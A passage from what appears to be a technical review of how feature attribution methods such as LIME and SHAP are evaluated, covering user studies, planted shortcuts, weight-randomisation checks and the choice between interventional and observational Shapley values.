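Explanations raised accuracy by six to nine points compared with data and score, but lowered it by two to five points compared with data alone, so a study without the data-alone condition in the first row would have reported only the improvement. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences between explainers. Adding the score to the data did lower accuracy significantly by the study's standard, probably because a score near the threshold gives the analyst little information but may still influence the decision.

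Analysts decided significantly faster with any of the three explainers than with data alone, but they always worked through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the speed. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly. LIME used only 34 of the 111 columns across all its explanations, and one column appeared in 90% of the explanations. An explanation that is nearly the same for every payment does little to help an analyst decide about a particular one, even if that column does drive the score.

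### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Researchers would like an automatic score that predicts the results of studies with people, which are slow and expensive. Nguyen compared workers' accuracy with two scores based on deleting words. The first is the share of words one must delete, in order of importance, to change the network's answer. The second is comprehensiveness, the drop in the answer's probability, averaged over deleting the top word, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

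On film reviews, workers guessed correctly more often when the explanation had a larger drop in probability, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.37 depending on whether the network was right and which answer it gave. On newsgroup messages, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. Nguyen calls the relationship moderate. For reviews, the drop in probability, the network's confidence and the type of answer together explained only 13% of the variation in workers' accuracy. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the accuracy figure for each explanation is a rough estimate from only five workers.

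Nguyen and colleagues compared users' accuracy on image tasks with scores that measure how well heatmaps agree with human annotations. They scored each heatmap against a box that annotators had drawn around the object, using intersection over union, the pointing game and a threshold for overlap. The correlations between these scores and users' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and Extremal Perturbation on both image sets. Users often made the right decision even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

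These correlations, too, rest on few judgements per image, sometimes only two. They also cover only images the classifier labelled correctly, where the right decision is always to accept. A heatmap's match with the annotators' box might still matter on images the classifier mislabelled, where users have to notice the mistake. To test that, a study would need people's marks for the wrong label too, like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

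## Whether attributions find the inputs a model is known to use

As Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni pointed out, a low agreement score doesn't show whether the attribution method is at fault. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on models whose important inputs they already know. They can choose a model simple enough that they can read its weights, or train a model to depend on a feature they planted in the data. They can also erase what a model has learned by randomising its weights, and check whether the explanation changes.

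### Models with readable weights

Logistic regression multiplies each word's value by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, so the words that contributed most to a prediction can be listed exactly. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) compared this true list with those from LIME and SHAP, for a model that used notes on intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. For one note, SHAP's top words matched the true ones except that "coumadin", a blood thinner, replaced "numbertoken", which stood for any number in the text. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" with the true one.

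This seems to count against LIME, though the word lists come from a single note. Naylor and colleagues report a similar pattern for a second readable model, an explainable boosting machine. They don't say how many altered copies of the note LIME made, and LIME needs many copies to separate the effects of the words in a long note.

The test also suited SHAP. For a model that only adds up contributions, a word's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value in the note and its average value. Most words are rare, so their average values are close to zero and their SHAP scores are close to their true contributions. Numbers probably appear in nearly every note, which would explain why "numbertoken" dropped off SHAP's list.

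Naylor and colleagues also used the true contributions to check two automatic scores. Lower is better on both, but SHAP scored lower each time than the true contributions, which are the correct explanation. The first score, infidelity, measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes. On logistic regression, it was 0.00184 for SHAP, 0.00192 for the true contributions and 0.00195 for LIME. The second measures how much an explanation changes when similar words replace some of the words in the text. It was 0.41 for SHAP, 1.08 for LIME and 1.84 for the true contributions.

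Another problem with scores based on removing words is that they can favour attribution methods that do the same. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared single-word deletion with input marginalisation, which has BERT suggest replacements for a word and averages the model's output over them. On film-review sentences, deletion did better (0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better) when the score also deleted words. Input marginalisation did better (0.492 against 0.507) when the score replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can have this bias too.

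### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in the training data of BERT and an LSTM. They inserted tokens that did not occur in the original data at random positions in copies of real texts, and labelled each copy by a rule about those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

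Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone predicted nothing. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of words. They cite work on film-review classifiers that largely ignored the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which no word means much alone.

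To check that the models used the tokens, the researchers tested the models on new texts whose labels followed the rule and could not be predicted from anything else in the text. Models trained with the planted texts labelled at least 99.7% correctly, while models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning the top word for the single-token rule and the top two words for the others. The figures are averages over film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. LIME made 3,000 copies of each text, replacing some of the words with the token for an unknown word.

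| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradients, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradients, averaged | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradients times embeddings | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
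| Integrated gradients, best reference text | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

LIME nearly always found a single decisive token, so missing such tokens probably explains little of its disagreement with annotators. However, its success depends on its settings. With 100 altered copies of each comment instead of 3,000, its score for BERT on Wikipedia comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

LIME found only about three quarters of the tokens that worked in pairs. For BERT on full film reviews with the token-in-context rule, a reader would have to read the top 97 words in LIME's ranking, on average, to see both tokens, compared with the top two when words were ranked by the L2 norm of the gradients. When LIME deleted words, as the package does by default, its averages on BERT for the two-token rules fell to about 0.67 and 0.66.

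The two ways of combining gradients gave results of 0.99 and 0.41 on BERT for a single token. Atanasova and colleagues had found that the same choice made almost no difference to how well plain gradients agreed with annotators. Their data were different, but the contrast suggests that a comparison with human rationales can miss a serious fault in a method. The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, so a result on one network doesn't carry over to another.

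Bastings and colleagues trained one model for each setting and did not test SHAP. Their shortcuts were perfect predictors. Real shortcuts are usually weaker and mixed with valid evidence, so attribution methods would probably find fewer of them.

### Artefacts planted in images

A model may ignore a planted feature if it can get the right answer without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background also predicted the label. A network trained on it was accurate when given only the animal or only the background, so nobody could know which one a correct attribution map should highlight. The paper makes a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), an earlier test with planted features.

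Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original evidence useless. They kept each image's label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, then added an artefact to the images whose new label was positive. Without the artefact, expected accuracy is at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r),$$

which is 50% when *r* is 0.5. On 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>, so a network that does so must be using the artefact.

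Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart. The artefact was blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a strip of shifted colour, a strip of noise or a watermark. Seventy networks passed 95% accuracy, and the team measured the share of their total attribution that fell inside the area where the artefact could appear. This share should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for areas covering 40% of the image, where a map that spread attribution evenly would score 40%. LIME, Grad-CAM and two gradient methods did worse.

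A watermark's influence was often easier to detect when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can label a picture negative because it has no watermark, but LIME only greys out parts of the picture, so it can't test the effect of adding one. SHAP assigned more importance to more visible watermarks, but people need most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

This measure is strict because small errors add up over the whole image. Suppose LIME gives the patch with the watermark a score of 0.5 and each of 99 other patches a score of 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Only 34% of the total absolute attribution is on the watermark patch, but someone shown the five highest-scoring patches would spot the watermark at once. A low share is therefore consistent with LIME's good results on single tokens.

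Zhou and colleagues also tested attention on beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. The networks classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so they must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. Attention had agreed well with annotators in *ERASER*. It may have done poorly here because this kind of network mixes information from nearby words before it computes attention, so an article can affect the output through its neighbours.

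Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before relying on it. Developers would train a model that must use a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature.

### Randomised weights

Researchers can also test a method on an existing model by replacing what the model has learned with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a network's layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also examined networks trained on random labels. Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the training data. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to edge detectors, which outline objects in a picture without any training. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed.

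One method with poor results multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In an example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the outline of a bird stays visible however many of the model's layers have random weights. Multiplying by the pixel's value makes this likely. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape stays visible. A person would probably find such a map convincing.

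Input marginalisation has a similar fault on text. When "hot" is masked in a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts it with a probability of 0.9997. Nearly every replacement is therefore "hot" again, and the average output can differ from the original by at most 0.0003. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times, and the attribution score for "hot" stayed near zero each time.

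LIME should pass the weight-randomisation test more easily, because it computes its scores only from the model's outputs. But passing proves little, since a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would also give a completely different map after each step, and its maps would be useless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore treats the test as a minimum requirement.

Failing a randomisation test is also hard to interpret. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, even a random network's output may depend mostly on the object, in which case a faithful map would still outline it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises evaluating explanations by randomising a network from the output layer down. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some measures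 distinguished maps from before and after randomisation that looked very similar to the eye.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the saliency maps of an image classifier and found that they changed considerably when all the classifier's weights were random. For the final classification layer, the correlation between the pixels' ranks fell more steeply than the correlation between their scores.

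### Disagreement between LIME and SHAP

When researchers don't know what a model uses, they can compare attribution methods. In one example from Bastings and colleagues, BERT classified a sentence containing the name "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradients gave that word the highest score in the sentence, while LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model reacted to famous names would learn little from comparing these scores.

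In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a model that combines five others and uses 17 columns of data to predict whether borrowers will default. The two methods shared eight of their top ten columns. Two random lists of ten out of 17 would share 5.9 on average and at least eight about 5% of the time, so this overlap is less impressive than it sounds.

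The methods agreed less on order. SHAP and LIME ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight shared columns the same way and eight the opposite way. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The p-value was 0.18, so the rankings could be unrelated, but eight columns are too few to reliably detect moderate agreement. Tau also leaves out the largest disagreement, over whether the applicant owns a home outright. LIME ranked this column first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it wasn't among the shared eight.

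Some of the difference may come from the samples, since Pratama and Tseng used 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. But the methods can also disagree when both are correct, as in the "not bad" example, where the words interact. This can happen even when inputs don't interact. Suppose that owning a home lowers a risk score by 0.30, requesting a large loan raises it by 0.20, and the two effects add. Suppose also that 10% of applicants own a home and half request a large loan.

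LIME compares an applicant with similar ones who differ in home ownership, so the score for ownership is 0.30 in size for everyone. SHAP compares the applicant with the average. A homeowner's score is −0.30 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.27, but the score for someone who doesn't own a home is only −0.30 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.03, because most other applicants don't own one either.

| Column | LIME, average size of score | SHAP, average size of score |
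|---|---|---|
| Owns a home (10% of applicants) | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Wants a large loan (50% of applicants) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

LIME ranks home ownership first and SHAP ranks the loan first, but neither ranking is wrong. Something similar may have happened in the credit audit, where the disputed column is also yes-or-no.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the difference between the output and a fixed starting value. LIME isn't, since it can give the same explanation for two inputs to which the model gives different predictions. But consistency doesn't show that a method found the right features, because a method that always assigned the whole output to the first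 column would also be perfectly consistent.

Pratama and Tseng's system rescaled and averaged the scores from SHAP and LIME, and they conclude that averaging rankings that differ this much does not produce a consensus. In the example above, an average would mix the answers to two questions: how an applicant's risk would change if she owned a home (LIME's 0.30) and what sets her apart from the average applicant (SHAP's 0.03).

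## Whether attributions describe the model or the data

Pratama and Tseng computed SHAP scores by comparing each loan applicant with the average applicant in a sample. A different sample would have given the same applicant different scores, even with the same model.

Data can affect an attribution in two ways. A model trained on different data may rely on different features, in which case a faithful explanation should also differ. The explanation method also uses its own data to represent an input with a feature missing, so changing that data can change the explanation even if the model stays the same.

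It is easy to confuse what a model relies on with the true relationships in its data. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four inputs, trained five kinds of model on them and computed SHAP values for each model. In the formula, the share of available credit in use has an importance of 25 and missed payments have 24. SHAP gave 24.0 and 22.4 for a random forest, but 22.6 and 25.4 for a convolutional network, which reverses the order. Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, so by that definition the network's explanation is wrong. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition it may be right, because the network may have learned to give more weight to missed payments. All five models had low errors, so a model's accuracy doesn't show which features it relies on.

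### Where LIME uses data

LIME for tables takes three things from its reference data: the edges of each column's bins, and the mean and the variance of the values in each bin. For a model that only adds up weighted columns, Garreau and von Luxburg derived the score that LIME approaches as the number of altered rows grows:

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\cdot\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\big(\tilde\mu_{j,b^*}-\tilde\mu_{j,b}\big),$$

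where $\lambda_j$ is the model's weight for column *j*, *p* is the number of bins, $\tilde\mu_{j,b}$ is the average value that LIME draws from bin *b*, and $b^*$ is the bin that contains the row's own value. Only $\lambda_j$ comes from the model. The rest of the formula compares the row's bin with the other bins, so it depends on the reference data.

Suppose the model's weight and the row's value are both 1. If the reference data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The row falls in the third bin and scores 3.3. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the same row falls in the lowest bin and scores −10. Both scores make sense, since a value of 1 is slightly above the middle of the first set and near the bottom of the second.

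A score can also be 0 however large the model's weight is. With five bins between −10 and 10, the row falls in the middle bin. The values in that bin average 0, and so do the values in the other four combined, so the score is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a test with ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought every score close to zero. They consider it a fault because the number of bins has nothing to do with the model.

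Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that a column the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. This holds even if the column is closely correlated with one the model uses, because LIME samples each column's values independently.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, defends this rough use of data. It argues that the altered rows only need to explore the model's behaviour near the original row, so a bell curve that mimics the data is good enough. The width of that curve still affects which features LIME finds. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) simulated data with eight features, split it into six regions with a decision tree and gave each region its own linear rule. LIME tended to find the features that mattered within a region when it sampled close to the row, and the features that the tree used everywhere when it sampled more widely.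 By default, LIME based the width on the training data's variance.

LIME for text needs no reference data because it only deletes words from the text it explains. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that if a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. So if a model checks only for "San", LIME gives "Francisco" a score of 0, although the two words usually appear together.

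### Interventional and observational Shapley values

A Shapley value depends on *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the method has to fill in the other features and average the outputs. There are two common ways to do this:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big],$$

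where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the features to fill in. Interventional Shapley values use the first formula, which draws the missing features from the whole reference population. Observational Shapley values use the second, which draws them only from cases that share the known values. If a model uses age and pension income and the known age is nine, the interventional version tries out the pensions of retired people, while the observational version tries only the pensions of nine-year-olds.

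In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the choice of value function, *v*, is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The observational and interventional versions generally agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational formula but approximated it with the interventional one because the latter is much easier to compute.

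Both versions also need a reference population. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict footballers' market value and explained its prediction for one goalkeeper, whose reflexes were rated 82. Compared with all players, his reflexes raised his predicted value considerably. Compared with other goalkeepers, they raised it less, and compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, they lowered it. A coach who wants to know what the player should improve needs the last comparison, though the first would probably be the default.

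Woźnica and colleagues found a similar change in a credit model's attributions for an applicant who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important column when the reference group included all customers, but late payments and use of available credit mattered more when the group included only customers who had defaulted. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices such as the reference group along with their scores.

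### A model that ignores one of its features

Suppose a model has two features but uses only the first, so that $f(x)=x_1$. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*. The Shapley formula uses four values of *v*.

| Known features | Interventional *v* | Observational *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $r x_2$ |
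| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional version then uses the overall average of $x_1$, which is 0, regardless of $x_2$. The observational version uses the average of $x_1$ among cases with that value of $x_2$, which is $r x_2$ for features of this kind.

Averaging each feature's effect over the two possible orders gives, for the observational version,

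$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(x_1-0)+(x_1-r x_2)\big]=x_1-\frac{r x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(r x_2-0)+(x_1-x_1)\big]=\frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

For the interventional version, the same calculation gives $\phi_1=x_1$ and $\phi_2=0$.

With $r=0.9$, the observational scores at $x=(1,1)$ are 0.55 for the feature the model uses and 0.45 for the one it ignores, so the ignored feature gets 45% of the credit. At $x=(0.45,1)$, the scores are 0 and 0.45, so the ignored feature gets all the credit. A developer who read the second pair of scores as a description of the model would delete the feature it uses.

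In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used a similar example, with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value, to argue that observational values are the wrong choice. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. One learns what an input does by setting it to a chosen value and leaving the other inputs as they were, which leads to the interventional formula. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the real world, because someone can enter any combination of numbers into the model.

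They also ran a numerical test. They repeatedly picked four columns at random from a set of smartphone measurements, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with the correct answer, which they defined as the model's weight for a feature times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Interventional values came closer, but the interventional formula gives exactly this answer for a linear model. The test therefore shows how much the two kinds of value differ on real data, but not which one a user should want.

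*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether an attribution should credit features that influence the model only indirectly. Some researchers think it should. For example, if a lender removes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcodes, an explanation that gives ethnicity no credit could hide discrimination. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't change the output. The paper identifies serious problems with both approaches. Observational Shapley values, which can credit indirect influence, require modelling how the features are related, while interventional values, which don't credit it, depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

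*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another way to fill in missing features, based on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the example above, then setting $x_2$ to 1 raises $x_1$ to 0.9 on average, and $x_2$ gets a score of 0.45. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets 0. This makes indirect credit easier to interpret, but the user has to know the causes and often can't learn them from the data alone.

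### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. They compared the two on linear models, where they could compute observational values by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

The first comparison used a national health survey of 25,535 people in the United States. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Body-mass index therefore had an interventional score of zero, but its observational score was not zero because it is correlated with features that the model uses. Including it in the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other features. An observational explanation can therefore depend on which unused features the analyst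 includes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that developers have excluded. They also note that a plain analysis of correlations can reveal this. That analysis would probably be easier to interpret, since it doesn't mix the correlation with the credit given to other features.

The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to change the model's decision would do better to follow that ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not change the prediction.

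The test involved no real applicants, and its result follows largely from how interventional values are calculated. In a logistic regression, a feature's interventional value is the amount by which the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average, so the test uses nearly the same quantity as the ranking. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. Someone who asks for a smaller loan will usually have smaller repayments too, and nobody can change their age.

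The gene experiment gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random as the true causes, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso model, which keeps few features and tends to pick only some from each correlated group. When they ranked genes by average Shapley value, the observational ranking included more of the 40 true causes at every point in the list. Both rankings did better than a random order.

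The difference arises because the lasso tends to drop correlated genes. Suppose two genes are almost always active together but only one affects the drug response. The lasso may keep the other one and drop the true cause, whose interventional value will then be zero. Observational values split the credit between the two genes, so a biologist will test both. But this also gives credit to the gene with no effect, which could waste a lot of laboratory work in a set where few genes were true causes and many were correlated with them.

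Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights across correlated features. With interventional values, it recovered more true causes than the lasso did, and they report that it did about as well as the lasso did with observational values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. For this purpose, it may be simpler to change the model than to change the explanation.

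Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand a particular model or the process that produced the data. They consider interventional values best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. This suits a rejected loan applicant, who has to deal with the lender's model even if it has learned the wrong patterns. A doctor's needs are less clear, because she may want to know both why the model gave a patient a high risk and whether treating the highlighted problem would help. Neither kind of Shapley value can show whether treatment would help without further assumptions about causes.

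### Filling in missing words

The same choice arises for text. Deleting a word ignores what the surrounding words reveal about it. Input marginalisation, the method that Pham and colleagues compared with single-word deletion, fills the gap with words that BERT considers likely in that context, much as observational Shapley values fill in a missing column. In its simplest form, the score of word *i* is

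$$a_i=f(x)-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word and $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for the replacement *w*. The method applies this idea to log odds rather than probabilities.

A word that BERT can easily predict, such as "hot" in the sentence about hot air balloons, gets a score near zero, however much the classifier depends on it. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, the score can't exceed $1-q$. For "stepping", in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, the limit is 0.021.

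The two-feature model shows the same effect. Removing $x_1$ and filling it in from $x_2$ changes the output from 1 to 0.9 at $x=(1,1)$, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of 0.1. Observational Shapley values give it 0.55 because they also count the order in which $x_1$ is added first, when $x_2$ is not yet known and can't be used to predict it. Input marginalisation always removes a word from an otherwise complete text, so it only scores a predictable word when the words that predict it are already present.

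Predictable words are common. Across three datasets, BERT predicted the exact missing word 49% to 65% of the time, and it assigned those correct predictions an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86.

People often mark such words as important, which lowered the method's agreement with human judgements. The table shows each method's intersection over union with human annotations at its best cut-off.

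| Data | Input marginalisation | Single-word deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by at least two people | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by all three people | 0.281 | 0.341 |
| Questions about passages | 0.044 | 0.089 |

On e-SNLI, the gap was much larger for words that everyone marked. Scores for questions about passages are low partly because people marked whole sentences there, while both methods score single words.

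Pham and colleagues then tried a similar change in LIME. They filled the gaps it normally leaves with BERT's most likely words, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. To compare the two versions, they removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words from every text, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly further with the BERT version in every setting, which suggests that its highest-scoring words were more informative.

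This test, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids testing a classifier on texts unlike its training data. But it trains a new classifier, so it measures how much the removed words help predict the label, not whether the original classifier used them. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and the original classifier relied only on "superb", removing that word may barely affect a new classifier that learns to use "wonderful". The better ROAR scores are therefore evidence that LIME with BERT describes the data well, and weaker evidence that it describes the model.

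Agreement with people didn't improve when BERT filled the gaps. On film-review sentences, intersection over union was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with BERT, and F1 fell from 0.568 to 0.557. Training BERT further on film reviews made no real difference. These differences are small. *LIME-LLM* also fills gaps with a language model, but its variant agreed with people better than ordinary LIME did, so the method of filling the gaps seems to matter more than whether they are filled.

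### Off-distribution queries

Interventional values and LIME both rely on the model's outputs for off-distribution inputs, which its training gave it no reason to handle sensibly.

The two-feature model can show what goes wrong. Suppose it has one extra rule:

$$f(x)=x_1+100\,\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-3).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 3 about once in 100 billion cases, so the model still outputs $x_1$ for practically everyone. But interventional scores combine one person's $x_1$ with another person's $x_2$, and some of those combinations trigger the rule. At $x=(1,1)$, the interventional scores become 1.42 and −0.42 instead of 1 and 0. The observational scores stay at 0.55 and 0.45 because they hardly ever use such combinations.

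In this case, neither explanation would help a user who wants to know how the model treats real people. But someone checking the software for hidden rules would find it useful to see that $x_2$ can matter. The interventional scores correctly describe the function, including the parts that never affect anyone.

Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered text classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of the larger drop comes from lost evidence, because a text with half its words missing may no longer contain enough to support the right answer. The rest comes from the classifier's reaction to broken sentences, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The small drop for single words may explain why more natural replacements helped LIME in the ROAR tests but gave input marginalisation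 no advantage.

### Training on the altered inputs

Another solution is to change the model so that altered inputs are no longer unusual for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for language models. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models.

They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within a stated margin, how the output changes when someone alters the input. The alterations must also be "training-supported", meaning that developers trained the model on such altered inputs or explicitly prepared it for them. Filling gaps with zeros or random words usually fails the second condition, so the change in output may only show how the model responds to unfamiliar input.

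Steerling-8B, their language model with 8 billion parameters, meets the condition because of how it is trained. Training replaces words with a special mask, and the model has to reconstruct them. The share of masked words varies from none to all, so the model sees texts with many different gaps. To explain an output, one masks a word and records how much the output's score changes. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is the company's own comparison, and it measures the model's capability, not the accuracy of its attributions.

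This approach doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model trained in the usual way. Developers of ordinary classifiers could get part of the benefit by adding texts with deleted words, similar to LIME's altered copies, to the training set.

Masking during training also changes what the attribution measures. Suppose developers train a model to predict $x_1$ from both features, but often mask one of them during training. When only $x_2$ is visible, the best prediction is $r x_2$, so a well-trained model outputs 0.9 when $x_2$ is 1. Masking $x_1$ at $x=(1,1)$ now lowers the output by only 0.1, just as in input marginalisation, and the Shapley values computed with masks are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. These are the observational values, but they now also describe the model correctly, because it uses $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing.

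A language model trained to fill in masked words can probably infer "hot" from "air balloons", in which case masking "hot" will have little effect on its output. Training on masked inputs would then make the measurement trustworthy without making it agree more closely with the words that people mark.

### Which kind people's judgements resemble

Lundberg and Lee's survey can't show whether people prefer interventional or observational credit. Participants learned how a sickness score depended on fever and cough, but not how often the two symptoms occur together, so they couldn't credit one symptom for what it indicates about the other.

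Pham and colleagues' results are more relevant to the question. Annotators marked words such as "stepping" and "stone" although each is easy to guess from the other, and single-word deletion matched their marks better than input marginalisation on all three datasets. This suggests that people give a word no less credit when its neighbours make it predictable. These results are only indirect evidence about Shapley values, since observational Shapley values share credit between related features instead of removing it from both.

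In another respect, annotators' judgements are about the data, because annotators never see the model. A doctor who marked the important entries in a patient's record might well include body-mass index, and she couldn't know that it wasn't among the inputs to Chen and colleagues' model. Her marks would then agree better with the observational explanation, but this wouldn't show that she thinks an unused feature deserves credit for a model's output.

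To separate judgements about the model from judgements about the data, researchers would have to tell participants which features the model uses. For example, they could explain that the mortality model uses waist circumference but not body-mass index, show that the two are closely correlated, and ask participants to divide the credit for one prediction between the two measurements. The answers might also depend on whether participants were asked about the computer's prediction or the patient's risk.

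## Whether data augmentation changes agreement in text classifiers

If LIME's top words look wrong to people because the model relies on the wrong words, developers can try to fix the model. Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, tried this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set. They compared two classifiers that both correctly labelled a glowing film review as positive. LIME's top words were "a", "moving" and "can" for one and "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" for the other. Chen and Ji wanted more explanations like the second without losing accuracy.

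### Deleting the sentiment words

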